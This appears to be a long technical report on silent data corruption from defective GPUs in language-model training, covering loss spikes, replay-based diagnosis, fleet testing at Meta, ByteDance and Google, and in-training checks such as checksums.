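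Google detected corruption in about 0.015% of steps while training Gemini 2.5, far below the level at which perplexity began to worsen. This is reassuring for a typical run, although Google may have missed some errors. A large run would also dilute one GPU's errors among thousands of replicas instead of 16. The main risk is a chip that fails often. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error every time engineers repeated the workload that had exposed them.

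Frequent faults can do more harm than an unlucky random seed. In the 10,000-step runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, injected faults raised the smallest model's loss by 0.11, whereas fault-free runs with 12 different seeds had a spread of 0.002. Those faults were unrealistically frequent, but Zheng and colleagues also list weaker learning among the first signs of GPUs confirmed to be defective at ByteDance.

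### Why FP8 crashes most but rarely degrades silently

Tyagi and colleagues compared three number formats: FP16, bfloat16 and the 8-bit FP8. For the smaller GPT-2 model, the outcomes were:

| Format | Largest finite value | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 65,504 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 448 or 57,344, depending on the version | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

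FP8 runs crashed most often, but those that finished were nearly always normal. The researchers attribute this to the format's narrow range. A corrupted number either stays within that range, where its effect is limited, or becomes NaN and can stop the run. Few errors are large enough to damage the model but small enough for training to continue.

Bfloat16 crashed more often than FP16 despite having a far wider range, so range alone cannot explain the difference. The size of the errors may explain it. If the top exponent bit of a gradient of 0.001 flips, the result is about 66 in FP16 and 3.4 × 10³⁵ in bfloat16. The FP16 error can distort training while every number stays finite, whereas the bfloat16 error is much more likely to overflow in a later multiplication and crash the run. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

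Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient of the three formats because the perplexities of its finished models varied least. That ranking doesn't count crashes. But a developer mainly worried about undetected damage may prefer a format that crashes, since a crash is at least a sign that something went wrong.

### Lower test scores despite a normal loss

Perplexity does not measure everything a model can do, so Tyagi and colleagues gave some of the larger GPT-2 models two other tests. In the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a missing word in a story, and in the Winograd Schema Challenge, it works out what a pronoun refers to.

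Models that had recovered from loss spikes or drifted gradually scored lower than fault-free models on both tests, even though their perplexity was close to normal. The researchers conclude that faults can damage a model's abilities without affecting the loss.

The comparison does not establish this, because it lacks a measure of normal variation in the test scores. The 1% variation between fault-free runs applies only to perplexity. *Physics of Language Models* found that benchmark scores can vary much more between seeds. The Winograd test also has fewer than 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three percentage points.

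Scores fell on both tests and for both kinds of model, which suggests that the faults had an effect, since ordinary variation should raise some scores as well. But if the fault-free models scored well by chance, all the others would look worse by comparison. This probably happened on CosmosQA, where every changed model and the model trained with another seed were less accurate than the healthy one. Testing several fault-free models would show whether the drop in the GPT-2 scores is larger than normal variation.

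### Could a fault change a model's honesty or refusals?

A literature search covering papers since June 2025 found no study that tested whether silent corruption changes a model's honesty, refusals or similar dispositions. The experiments above measured loss, weights and accuracy. A model could keep its accuracy and still become more likely to mislead users, so these results don't show whether corruption affects such dispositions.

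One reason to doubt that a fault would produce a specific change is that random errors have no preferred direction. Suppose that moving the weights in one particular direction would make a model less honest. In a model with n weights, a random change of total size d moves the model along that direction by only about

d / √n

For 8 billion weights, this is about d/90,000. Almost all of a random change would be in other directions, and the rest would be equally likely to make the model more or less honest.

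This argument has limits, because most of the drift on the defective machines seems to have come from training itself, which does not move the weights at random. A small error can also have a large effect if training leaves a behavior undetermined. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, rounding alone greatly changed how often a model admitted failure, which is a form of honesty. A hardware error could presumably do the same. The change would be accidental, much like the effect of a new seed, because a different error could just as easily shift the behavior the other way.

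A persistent defect could have a more consistent effect. Random errors partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total of errors that always point the same way grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, random errors would add up to about 100 times the size of one error, and errors in the same direction would add up to 10,000 times that size.

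Some real defects probably cause errors in a consistent direction. About half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' circuit simulations were zeros, and a chip that keeps replacing the same kind of value with zero would repeatedly weaken the contribution of those values. Tyagi and colleagues attribute gradual drift to small, systematic errors in the backward pass. The risk may be greater when several GPUs share each layer, because a defective GPU then handles the same part of the layer throughout the run. Training would tend to correct a bias that raised the loss, but it might not correct one that affected only behavior the loss does not measure.

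A consistent arithmetic error is unlikely to affect a model's honesty in particular. The error depends on the numbers that reach the faulty circuit, and the same numbers can arise from many kinds of text. Training also usually shuffles the data, so a faulty machine would not process only examples about refusing harmful requests, for example.

Some weights matter far more than others. Altenbernd and colleagues found that larger changes in the weights did not always lead to a higher loss, and they assume that the effect depends strongly on which weights change. If a disposition depended on a small group of weights, damage there could alter it without much effect on the model's other abilities. But if that group contained only one weight in a million, an error in a single random weight would have a one in a million chance of hitting it. A fault would have to affect many weights, or the same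 ones repeatedly, to be a serious risk.

The timing of fine-tuning is a stronger reason for concern. Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually happens late in the process, in runs much shorter than pre-training. A late error leaves few steps for recovery, as shown by the score of zero on CosmosQA, where one pass through the training data took only about 790 steps.

In both the GPT-2 experiments and Amazon's follow-up, earlier faults usually did more damage. But those experiments compared earlier and later faults within pre-training, where even a late fault may leave thousands of steps for recovery. They do not show what happens when a fault occurs just before the end of fine-tuning, when few steps remain.

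Short runs also give faults less opportunity to occur. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a 10,000 GPU-hour fine-tuning run would have about a 0.5% chance of one. Most incidents would probably do little harm. Developers would easily notice if a model could no longer answer questions, but it would be much harder to spot that it had become slightly less likely to refuse certain requests.

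Researchers could test this with existing methods by fine-tuning a model on several defective machines, and on healthy ones with many different seeds, to refuse harmful requests. If refusal rates varied more across the defective machines than across seeds on the healthy ones, hardware faults would be an additional source of unpredictable behavior. If repeated runs on the same defective machine kept shifting the rate in the same direction, that would be evidence of a systematic effect.

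## When does a loss spike or crash point to faulty hardware, and what does recovery change?

A single loss spike or crash is weak evidence of faulty hardware, because both also happen on healthy machines. The evidence becomes strong when engineers repeat the same steps under deterministic settings and get different numbers. Whatever the cause, resuming from a checkpoint usually leads to different final weights.

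### Why the loss spikes on healthy machines

Loss spikes are routine in some large runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 376 spikes during the largest model's 450,000 steps of pre-training. The count includes spikes from stretches of training that the team later discarded.

A loss spike can occur when a particular batch of data meets a particular state of the weights. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, had about 20 spikes. After a spike, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered it, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes. When the team replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, the loss did not spike, so the data alone could not be the cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram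 and colleagues, 2026) cites this test and adds others on small models. In one spike, a single prediction had a loss of 610, and changing one token in the text before it cut the loss to 12.7. In these tests, skipping the batches that triggered spikes only delayed the next spike.

The optimizer can also become unstable. Suppose that a weight is a distance x from its best value and that its gradient is λx, where λ is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. With a step size of s, one update gives

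x_new = x − s · λ · x = (1 − s · λ) · x

If the step size s times the curvature λ is greater than 2, each update overshoots and leaves the weight further from its best value. In Adam, ignoring momentum, s is the learning rate divided by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. If the gradients stay small for a while, v shrinks and s grows until the updates overshoot. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in a language model with about 10 million weights. Before each of seven spikes, v shrank by about 0.1% per step for some of the weights, the fastest that a β₂ of 0.999 allows. A lower β₂ reduced the spikes, because v then catches up sooner when the gradients grow.

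Growing attention scores are another source of instability. When the scores for different tokens are far apart, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and a small change in the model can switch its attention to another. Kimi, a Chinese AI team, uses a remedy called QK-clip in its Kimi K2 model (no relation to K2-Horizon). After each step, the training software finds the largest attention score and calculates

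γ = min(t / largest score, 1)

where t is a chosen limit. It multiplies the queries by γ^α and the keys by γ^(1 − α), so every score shrinks by a factor of γ. With a limit of 1,000 and a largest score of 4,000, γ is 1/4, and an α of 1/2 halves both the queries and the keys. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on self-driving, also found that QK-clip removed spikes.

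Even ordinary rounding can end a run. Chen and colleagues trained small models for unusually long periods at high learning rates. The models' scores for possible next words drifted to large values, where bfloat16 cannot represent small differences, and the loss eventually diverged. When the final layer used 32-bit arithmetic, all five runs stayed stable. An engineer who saw a failure disappear after such a switch might wrongly suspect the chip's bfloat16 circuits.

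It is still unclear which of these causes matters most. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open question.

Changing the training settings can help show whether faulty hardware is causing loss spikes. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), spikes occurred with several data orders, came earlier with smaller batches and never appeared in models with fewer than ten layers. A much lower learning rate prevented them. This pattern suggests unstable training rather than a bad chip. But a lower learning rate can also hide a bad chip, since Amazon's defective machines did the most damage at the highest learning rate.

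### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance job that engineers ran ten times on the same cluster, each time from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in run 1 and again in a similar way in run 2, which a bug or an unlucky batch could explain. Runs 3 and 4 were normal, so the engineers suspected the hardware. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 then spiked at completely different steps from the first two. The engineers stopped the job, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

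The engineers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first few runs. If every run had a 60% chance of spiking, two in a row would both spike 36% of the time and both look normal 16% of the time. An engineer who stopped after run 2 would probably have searched the code for a bug. If the first two reruns had been normal, the job might have continued with the defective GPU still in it.

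K2-Horizon's largest model had a very different series of spikes. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within five steps of each other. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

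Spikes in such a narrow window suggest a problem with the data and the state of the model, although the report doesn't establish the cause. A chip that always fails on certain inputs could produce the same pattern, and only a replay on other machines would reveal the faulty chip.

Scattered spikes prove a hardware fault only if training is deterministic. Otherwise, rounding differences between runs could make an unstable model spike in one run but not in another. In the ByteDance case, engineers tested the machines because the spikes were scattered, and the tests identified the faulty GPU.

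A spike's disappearance after a repair is also weak evidence of faulty hardware, because many spikes disappear after any restart. Lei and colleagues show a job on around 10,000 GPUs in which the loss and gradient norm spiked, then stayed normal after engineers removed a GPU and resumed training. Their detection system had confirmed a wrong result on that GPU, which is stronger evidence than the recovery.

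### Crashes that look like software bugs

Two ByteDance crashes show why engineers often blame the code. Both happened in mixture-of-experts models.

In the first, the mismatched-sizes crash mentioned earlier, the software counted how many tokens each expert, or sub-network, should receive and separately built a table of which tokens to send. A GPU error corrupted the table, so it no longer matched the counts. For example, the counts might assign two tokens to each of two experts, four in total, while the table selected only three. The program crashed when it tried to divide the tokens among the experts.

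In the second case, the software divided each token's ID number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder. A correct remainder is always smaller than the vocabulary size, but the GPU returned one that was not. The program used this number to look up an entry past the end of a table and crashed with an out-of-bounds error. The impossible remainder was a clue to the hardware fault, but engineers would have seen it only if they had inspected the values before the crash.

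Suspecting the code first is still reasonable. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, traced one month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs:

| Symptom | Caused by infrastructure | Caused by users' code |
|---|---|---|
| Job stops making progress | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| NaN | 3 | 1 |

About two-thirds of the illegal memory accesses came from code. The "Infrastructure" column also includes network, storage and low-level software faults, so silent corruption accounts for only some of its cases.

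A software bug can also look like faulty hardware. Lei and colleagues found a bug in ByteDance's training software that read invalid data and then wrote to the wrong part of memory. As a result, two calculations that should have matched did not, which set off the alarm for silent data corruption.

### How Adept found a faulty machine

*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) is an early public account of such an investigation at the AI company Adept. The loss in one training run suddenly became NaN. The team restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the loss followed the same curve, but the NaN appeared at a different step. This was suspicious but not conclusive, because training was not deterministic.

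The team then made training deterministic. Repeated runs matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. In one run, the loss never became NaN and differed only slightly from the loss in every earlier run. Identical calculations on healthy hardware could not have produced either result. The slightly different loss was more worrying than the NaNs, because nobody would have noticed it without an exact comparison.

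The team ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine to find the faulty one. Within 1,000 seconds, one machine produced a different result from the others. After they replaced it, the main job ran for weeks without a NaN.

Elsen and colleagues report that errors usually appear within 1,000 seconds in such a test and almost never after 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). At ByteDance, some faulty GPUs went days between errors. Adept's figure may be low partly because a test of a few hours cannot find a fault that takes days to appear.

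They also argue that a well-designed modern model almost never goes from normal to NaN in a single step without a hardware problem. Three of ByteDance's four NaN incidents came from infrastructure, but four cases are too few to confirm the rule. Wan and colleagues list bad data and software bugs as other causes of NaNs.

### How to tell a bad chip from a bad batch

Engineers can separate hardware faults from other causes by replaying the steps before the problem, first on the same machines and then on others. Recreating the original conditions is hard because large jobs change constantly. Wan and colleagues describe a 1,000-GPU job that went through 28 runs in ten days, and counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes across ByteDance's jobs in three months. If a failure follows a restart with new code, either the code or a machine could be responsible.

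The original run must have been deterministic too, so that its log is a valid third result to compare:

| Replay on the same machines | Replay on other machines | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original, including the spike | Also matches | Data, code or optimizer, or an error already in the checkpoint |
| Matches the original, including the spike | Gives different numbers and no spike | A chip that fails every time on these inputs |
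| Gives different numbers each time | Gives the same numbers each time | An intermittent fault in the original machines |
| Gives different numbers from the original and no spike | Matches the first replay | An error in the original run that has not recurred |

If the spike recurs on replay, that rules out a hardware fault only during the replayed steps. If an earlier error has already damaged the weights or optimizer state, healthy machines will reproduce the spike too. Engineers can check for this by repeating the test from an older checkpoint.

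Under deterministic settings, if both replays look healthy but don't match the original log, the mismatch is evidence that something went wrong, even if nobody can reproduce it. The cause could have been a particle strike or a defective chip that errs once every few days, and only much longer testing could distinguish the two. An intermittent fault is most misleading in this case because engineers may dismiss it as a passing glitch and return the machines to service.

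The replacement machines could also contain a defective chip. If two sets of machines produce different results, a third can show which result is wrong. ByteDance now automates much of the search for defective chips, which can otherwise take days.

### How recovery changes the model

Teams usually respond to a serious spike by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. K2-Horizon's team did this 40 times for its largest model, not counting restarts from the latest checkpoint, and once went back 4,217 steps. Of the model's 376 spikes, 222 occurred in training that the team discarded, so those errors never entered the final weights.

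On healthy machines, a fully deterministic run would spike again at the same step after a rollback. Escaping a spike caused by the data or the optimizer requires a change, such as different batches, learning rate or rounding. But after a one-off hardware error, repeating the same steps exactly is the best recovery, because it produces the weights the run would have had without the error.

Skipping data changes what the model learns from. PaLM's team left out the batches that triggered spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a Chinese model with about 300 billion weights, describes a system that skips the affected update, puts its data back at a random later point, and lowers the learning rate if the spike continues. The model then sees the data in a different order, which in small image models was enough to change about one answer in ten. If a defective GPU caused the spike, skipping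 the batch discards good data and leaves the GPU in the job.

Data order can also change by accident. A checkpoint has to include the run's position in the data as well as the weights and the optimizer state. If the software reshuffles the data on restart, the model may see some examples twice and others not at all.

Removing a suspect machine often means removing a whole replica. At ByteDance, the job can resume on the remaining replicas while engineers examine the suspect one. If a job goes from 64 replicas to 63 and each still processes the same amount of data, every batch becomes 1.6% smaller. Giving some replicas more work would keep the batch size the same, but it would change how the gradients are summed and therefore the rounding.

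*COPUS* found that the loss could spike briefly when the batch size and learning rate increased together, because Adam's second-moment estimate still reflected gradients from before the change. If engineers restored many replicas at once and raised the learning rate to match, they could mistake such a spike for the return of the hardware fault.

### Checkpoints saved before anyone noticed

A rollback repairs the damage only if the checkpoint dates from before the first error. Zheng and colleagues estimated how many checkpoints a fault would pollute before engineers noticed it. In their table, the fault rate is the chance per step of a visible change in the loss, and the costs are shares of the computing needed for a full training run:

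| Fault rate | Expected steps before a visible change | Polluted checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

Rare faults take the most computing to find because each replay is unlikely to reproduce them. At a rate of 0.01%, finding one defective GPU through ordinary replays would take almost three times as much computing as training the model. The retraining figure in the last row looks too low. The first three rows imply a run of about 100,000 steps, so repeating 10,000 of them should take about 10% of the computing used for the full run. Zheng and colleagues describe their estimates as optimistic.

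Rolling back to just before the spike may not be enough. When Zheng and colleagues injected errors into training, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps. A rollback of 100 steps, like the one used for PaLM, could easily land on a checkpoint already affected by the error. Elsen and colleagues recommend going back far enough to be confident that the checkpoint is "uncontaminated".

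The last checkpoint from before the fault may no longer exist. K2-Horizon's team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. If a fault went unnoticed for 10,000 steps, the nearest clean checkpoint could be from up to 5,000 steps before the fault. The team would have to choose between repeating as many as 15,000 steps and keeping weights that are probably about as good as the correct ones.

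### What the training log records

A training log normally records the loss, gradient norm and learning rate at each step. Rollbacks appear in the log as jumps back in the step number, but the log may not give the reason for them. Published loss curves often leave rollbacks out. The main curve in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, omits the steps discarded in restarts, although a separate chart counts the spikes in them. K2-Horizon's team released its training logs and analyzed the discarded steps as well as those kept in the final run.

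The other changes are harder to reconstruct. The software may log a skipped update without listing the examples in the batch. The number of replicas and the machines that ran them usually appear in the cluster's scheduling records, which developers may store separately or delete. If the data order changed on restart, there may be no record of the change unless the software saved its position in the data.

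No ordinary log marks a checkpoint as polluted. The log contains whatever numbers the machines produced, right or wrong.

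## How are defective chips found outside a training run?

Operators look for defective chips by running calculations with known answers, before a chip enters service and repeatedly afterwards. These tests find many defective chips but miss others. In three studies of ByteDance GPUs, vendor diagnostics caught between 25% and 70% of the defective chips. Much of that variation is probably due to differences in which chips earlier tests had already removed.

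### From the factory to the data center

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, describe the stages of testing for a chip that ends up at Meta:

| Stage | What engineers test | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulated versions of the chip | Many months to a couple of years |
| Validation | The first physical samples | A few weeks to a few months |
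| Factory | Every chip | Kept short, because it limits production |
| Assembly | Complete racks of servers | A few days to a week |
| Installation (burn-in) | Racks connected to the data-center network | A few hours to a couple of days |
| Service | Machines in use | Repeated throughout the machine's life |

*ITHICA* describes two kinds of test that factories use. Scan tests use extra circuits inside the chip to feed patterns into its logic and read out the results. Functional tests run programs on the chip. Neither kind can cover every combination of inputs and operating conditions. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a test that multiplied a billion pairs per second would need about 585 years to check a single multiplier at one temperature and voltage.

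Large operators now keep testing machines in service because, according to Mitra and colleagues, far more defective chips leave the factory than industry targets allow. Testing used to end with burn-in, because operators expected any later fault to crash the machine or show up in its health reports, but silent faults do neither.

### Meta's three ways of checking a fleet

Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance. Before a firmware upgrade or a repair, Meta moves a server's work elsewhere, and Fleetscanner then runs test calculations on the server and compares the results with known answers. Its tests have averaged about a minute each. Fleetscanner took five to six months to cover the whole fleet in 2022, but by July 2025 Meta had cut this to 45 to 60 days.

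Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside live work. Meta ran about 2.5 billion of them a month, averaging 40 milliseconds each. Engineers had to adjust the tests for each type of workload to avoid noticeably slowing it down.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two methods on one family of CPU defects. The percentages are shares of all the defects that either method found:

| Found by | Share |
|---|---|
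| Both methods | 70% |
| Fleetscanner only | 23% |
| Ripple only | 7% |

Within 15 days, Ripple found the 70% of defects that both methods found, while Fleetscanner needed about six months to find them. The defects that only Ripple found appeared when the processor switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work. A long uninterrupted test does not reproduce that switching.

These shares add up to 100% because they leave out any defects that both methods missed. The overlap gives a rough idea of that number. If each method's chance of finding a defect did not depend on whether the other found it, then for every 100 defects found, the number missed by both would be

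23 × 7 / 70 ≈ 2.3

The true number is probably higher. Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so a defect missed by one method is more likely to be missed by the other.

The third method, Hardware Sentinel, analyzes the software errors that applications trigger in the operating system and looks for anomalies tied to particular processor cores, without running any tests. Errors that keep occurring on one core suggest a hardware defect, because a software bug should cause errors on many machines. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its test-based methods by 41%.

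Hardware Sentinel did much worse on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied the method at ByteDance, it caught only 17.5% of the defective ones. It can find a defective chip only if the chip's errors make software fail, and most of the incidents that AEGIS detected at ByteDance had no visible symptoms.

### Using a small training job as the test

General hardware tests do not closely resemble AI training, so some operators test machines with a small training job instead. Wan and colleagues describe ByteDance's version, which engineers run when the loss becomes NaN and the standard GPU and network tests find nothing. Each machine loads the same fixed weights into a reference model built like the one in the real job and runs one training step on the same input. Engineers remove any machine whose result does not match exactly.

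This check is quick and works the same way on every machine, but it covers only a few calculations. Meta's similar check runs a known model for a few steps, and Meta notes that it confirms correct results only for those inputs. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, three of the 15 defective machines produced no errors when the researchers compared individual parts of the model, so a short check like this could easily have missed them.

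Zheng and colleagues chose to replay the original job rather than run a small test model, because a replay is more likely to recreate the conditions that caused an error. But a replay needs a suspicious event to start from, so it cannot screen new machines before training.

### Why a defective chip can pass

A test has to use the right numbers. Lei and colleagues demonstrated this on the GPU that occasionally got −8.58 × 10²⁰ wrong. They multiplied its two input matrices, A and B, by scaling factors α and β:

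C = αA × βB

In exact arithmetic, this multiplies every result by αβ. On the defective GPU, errors appeared only for some ranges of the scaling factors. A test with the same matrix sizes and the same kernel could therefore have missed the defect just because its numbers were too large or too small. The number format also matters. Four of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in high-precision matrix multiplication but passed in bfloat16.

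Physical conditions can also hide a defect. Dixit and colleagues found that changes in voltage, clock frequency and temperature could trigger errors, and that busy servers can create hot spots even in a cooled data center. Defects can also appear as a device ages. In one experiment, they ran the same calculations on a device every day, and it failed only after six months.

Whether a defective processor gives the right answer can depend on the instructions it has just executed. In an example from *ITHICA*, researchers simulated a processor with one control signal stuck, so that it always indicated that a number was ready for use. A short program loaded a number from memory and then performed the same multiplication twice. The first multiplication started before the number had arrived and used zero instead, but the second, an instant later, was correct.

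*ITHICA*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and Google, uses this inconsistency to test for defects. Its tool makes the processor repeat individual instructions in an ordinary program and compare the results. The tool identified 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 at Google that were suspected or known to be defective. Its checks caught 39% more servers than the same programs' built-in checks of their final results. Only one of the defective servers made errors in a test of a single instruction. The others made errors only when running longer sequences of instructions or, in some cases, a full program.

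*ITHICA* concludes that the surrounding instructions predict errors better than the input values do. The ByteDance GPU's errors depended on the size of the numbers, which seems to conflict with this finding. But that GPU also gave the right answer on most repetitions with identical inputs, so the inputs alone cannot explain its errors. *ITHICA* also studied CPUs rather than GPUs, and its sample leans toward defects that depend on context because its method cannot detect an instruction that always gives the same wrong answer.

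Monitoring a chip for errors can make them less likely. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to the calculations on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra code changed the timing.

Rare errors also take a long time to reproduce. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the GPUs behind one fault. ByteDance's rarest fault caused one error in 100 million replays, so at one second per replay, an error would take about three years to appear on average.

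### Why the published catch rates differ

All three sets of catch rates for GPU diagnostics come from ByteDance:

| Study | Test | Share of defective hardware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
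| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostics | 2 of 8 machines |

The gap between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. A tool that catches 70% of defective machines would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier screening. Their eight machines had all passed strict stress tests before entering service, so the easiest defects to find were already gone. Suppose 100 defective GPUs arrive at a data center and a diagnostic tool catches 70 of them. The other 30 enter service. If the operator later runs the same tool on those 30, it might catch seven or eight more, because some have deteriorated or happen to make an error this time. The tool would then have caught 70% of the defective GPUs on arrival and about 25% of those already in service.

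The 30% found by Zheng and colleagues fits this explanation. Only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed cases were detected before deployment, so most of the defective GPUs had also passed at least one round of testing.

The 70% figure may be too high even for unscreened GPUs. Wan and colleagues don't say how many GPUs it is based on. Their engineers ran NVIDIA's diagnostics early in an investigation, and any defective GPU the diagnostics missed was counted only if another method found it. The studies may also have used different tools or versions.

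The lower rates are more relevant to engineers investigating a suspicious training run, because their GPUs have usually passed tests before. Suppose they think a GPU has a 50% chance of being defective. If the diagnostics catch 30% of defective GPUs and never flag a healthy one, a pass lowers that chance only to 41%.

Diagnostics also flag healthy machines, which engineers then remove and test unnecessarily. Running a diagnostic can even cause new problems. Wan and colleagues traced one training slowdown to a diagnostic run that had removed a setting for the GPUs' clock frequency.

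### Confirming and repairing a defect

Meta quarantines a machine that fails its tests. Engineers then investigate the fault and use what they learn to improve the tests. At ByteDance, a GPU that fails the hardware diagnostics goes straight to repair. If it passes, engineers repeatedly replay the part of the training job that triggered the alarm until they can reproduce the error in a single kernel. Zheng and colleagues report that this took less than an hour in their production cases.

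The positions of the wrong numbers can help locate the defect. On the ByteDance GPU with the faulty execution unit, the errors in a 768-by-2,048 output matrix recurred at regular intervals in both directions, mostly in groups of four neighboring values. This pattern first led Lei and colleagues to suspect a single unit. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory.

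A GPU can pass its tests after an attempted repair and still be defective. The ByteDance GPU that passed every offline test after a reboot had shown a memory fault beforehand. When its errors returned a month later, the diagnostic tool reported the same fault. The reboot had hidden the symptoms without repairing the hardware. Zheng and colleagues regard this kind of degradation as irreversible, which suggests that replacing a confirmed defective GPU is safer than resetting it.

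### What chip makers and operators propose

Several companies want to run factory-quality tests throughout a chip's life. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports that some data centers already run full factory test patterns on installed chips. Operators could repeat these tests daily, weekly or monthly. The tests should also help companies that want to keep servers for four or five years instead of two or three, because they need to know which servers are still sound.

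Another proposal is to build in sensors that measure how much spare time a chip's signals have before each clock tick. If that time shrinks, the operator can test or replace the chip before it makes errors. Test companies also recommend stress tests at high and low temperatures, because some faulty connections fail in the cold and others in the heat. Electron-beam inspection can find weak connections during manufacturing, but it checks only 10 to 15 billion structures an hour. A processor with 100 billion connections between its layers would take seven to ten hours, which is too long to inspect every chip.

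Most of these suggestions come from companies that sell the technology, and the article gives no figures for how many defective chips they catch. It also reports a belief that about 80% of silent corruption comes from defects already present at the factory, which would be a reason to improve factory tests. ByteDance's late failures suggest ageing more than factory defects, which would be a reason to test chips repeatedly in service. Both explanations may apply to some chips, because a connection can barely pass the final factory test and fail only after months of heavy use. Sensors and repeated testing would help in either case.

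The largest chip makers and operators also work together through the Open Compute Project. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* describes the project's 2025 white paper, in which experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other organizations stress the effect of silent corruption on large AI systems. The article promotes monitoring inside the chip as a way to predict failures. The Open Compute Project has also funded university research on silent corruption, and AMD, Arm and Intel were among the companies that helped choose which research to fund. Meta, which is designing its own AI chips, wants manufacturers to use error patterns from deployed chips to improve factory tests.

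Many of the best tests belong to chip makers or large operators, and outsiders cannot easily build on them. Research published in 2026 has made some of this testing more practical. *ITHICA* can turn ordinary programs into tests without confidential details of the chip's design. Tung and colleagues used more than three million hours of simulator time on 63 small GPU programs to show what realistic errors look like, so that other researchers can inject similar ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude from ByteDance's experience that passing a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable basis for accepting a GPU. They recommend that operators save the exact workload that exposed a suspected fault and replay it to confirm the defect.

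## How can corruption be caught while a model is training?

Operators can catch much of the corruption during training only if they check the calculations directly, which takes a few percent more computing. Most teams already watch the loss and the gradient norm, but these reveal few errors, and only late. Better methods calculate a result in two different ways, or repeat the same calculation, and compare the answers. Their main weakness is that a defective chip can make the same mistake both times.

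### Watching the loss and the gradients

The cheapest method uses numbers that the training software already records. An alarm goes off if the loss jumps, the gradient norm spikes or a NaN appears. Zheng and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing values during training and counting how many of the changes each method detected:

| What the method monitors | Faults caught | Average delay | Extra cost |
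|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | None |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | None |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter, ByteDance's diagnosis system | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Every intermediate value | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

The third method, from He and colleagues, does better than the first two because it examines the values the optimizer carries over from one step to the next.

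Small errors are hard to detect from the loss because training absorbs them. In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values by either 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5% from an unaltered run's, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On a real defective GPU, intermediate values went wrong well before the loss visibly changed. The loss and gradient norm also combine results from the whole cluster, so neither shows which GPU is at fault.

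Checking for NaNs takes almost no compute, but 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected at ByteDance caused no visible failure. Elsen and colleagues recommend comparing the replicas' weights and optimizer states, which also takes little compute. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this comparison misses errors from the forward or backward pass, because all replicas share them after all-reduce. It can still find a replica that went wrong afterwards, for example in the optimizer's arithmetic.

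### The checksum test

A matrix multiplication has a built-in way to check it. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and for any matrices A and B of matching sizes,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

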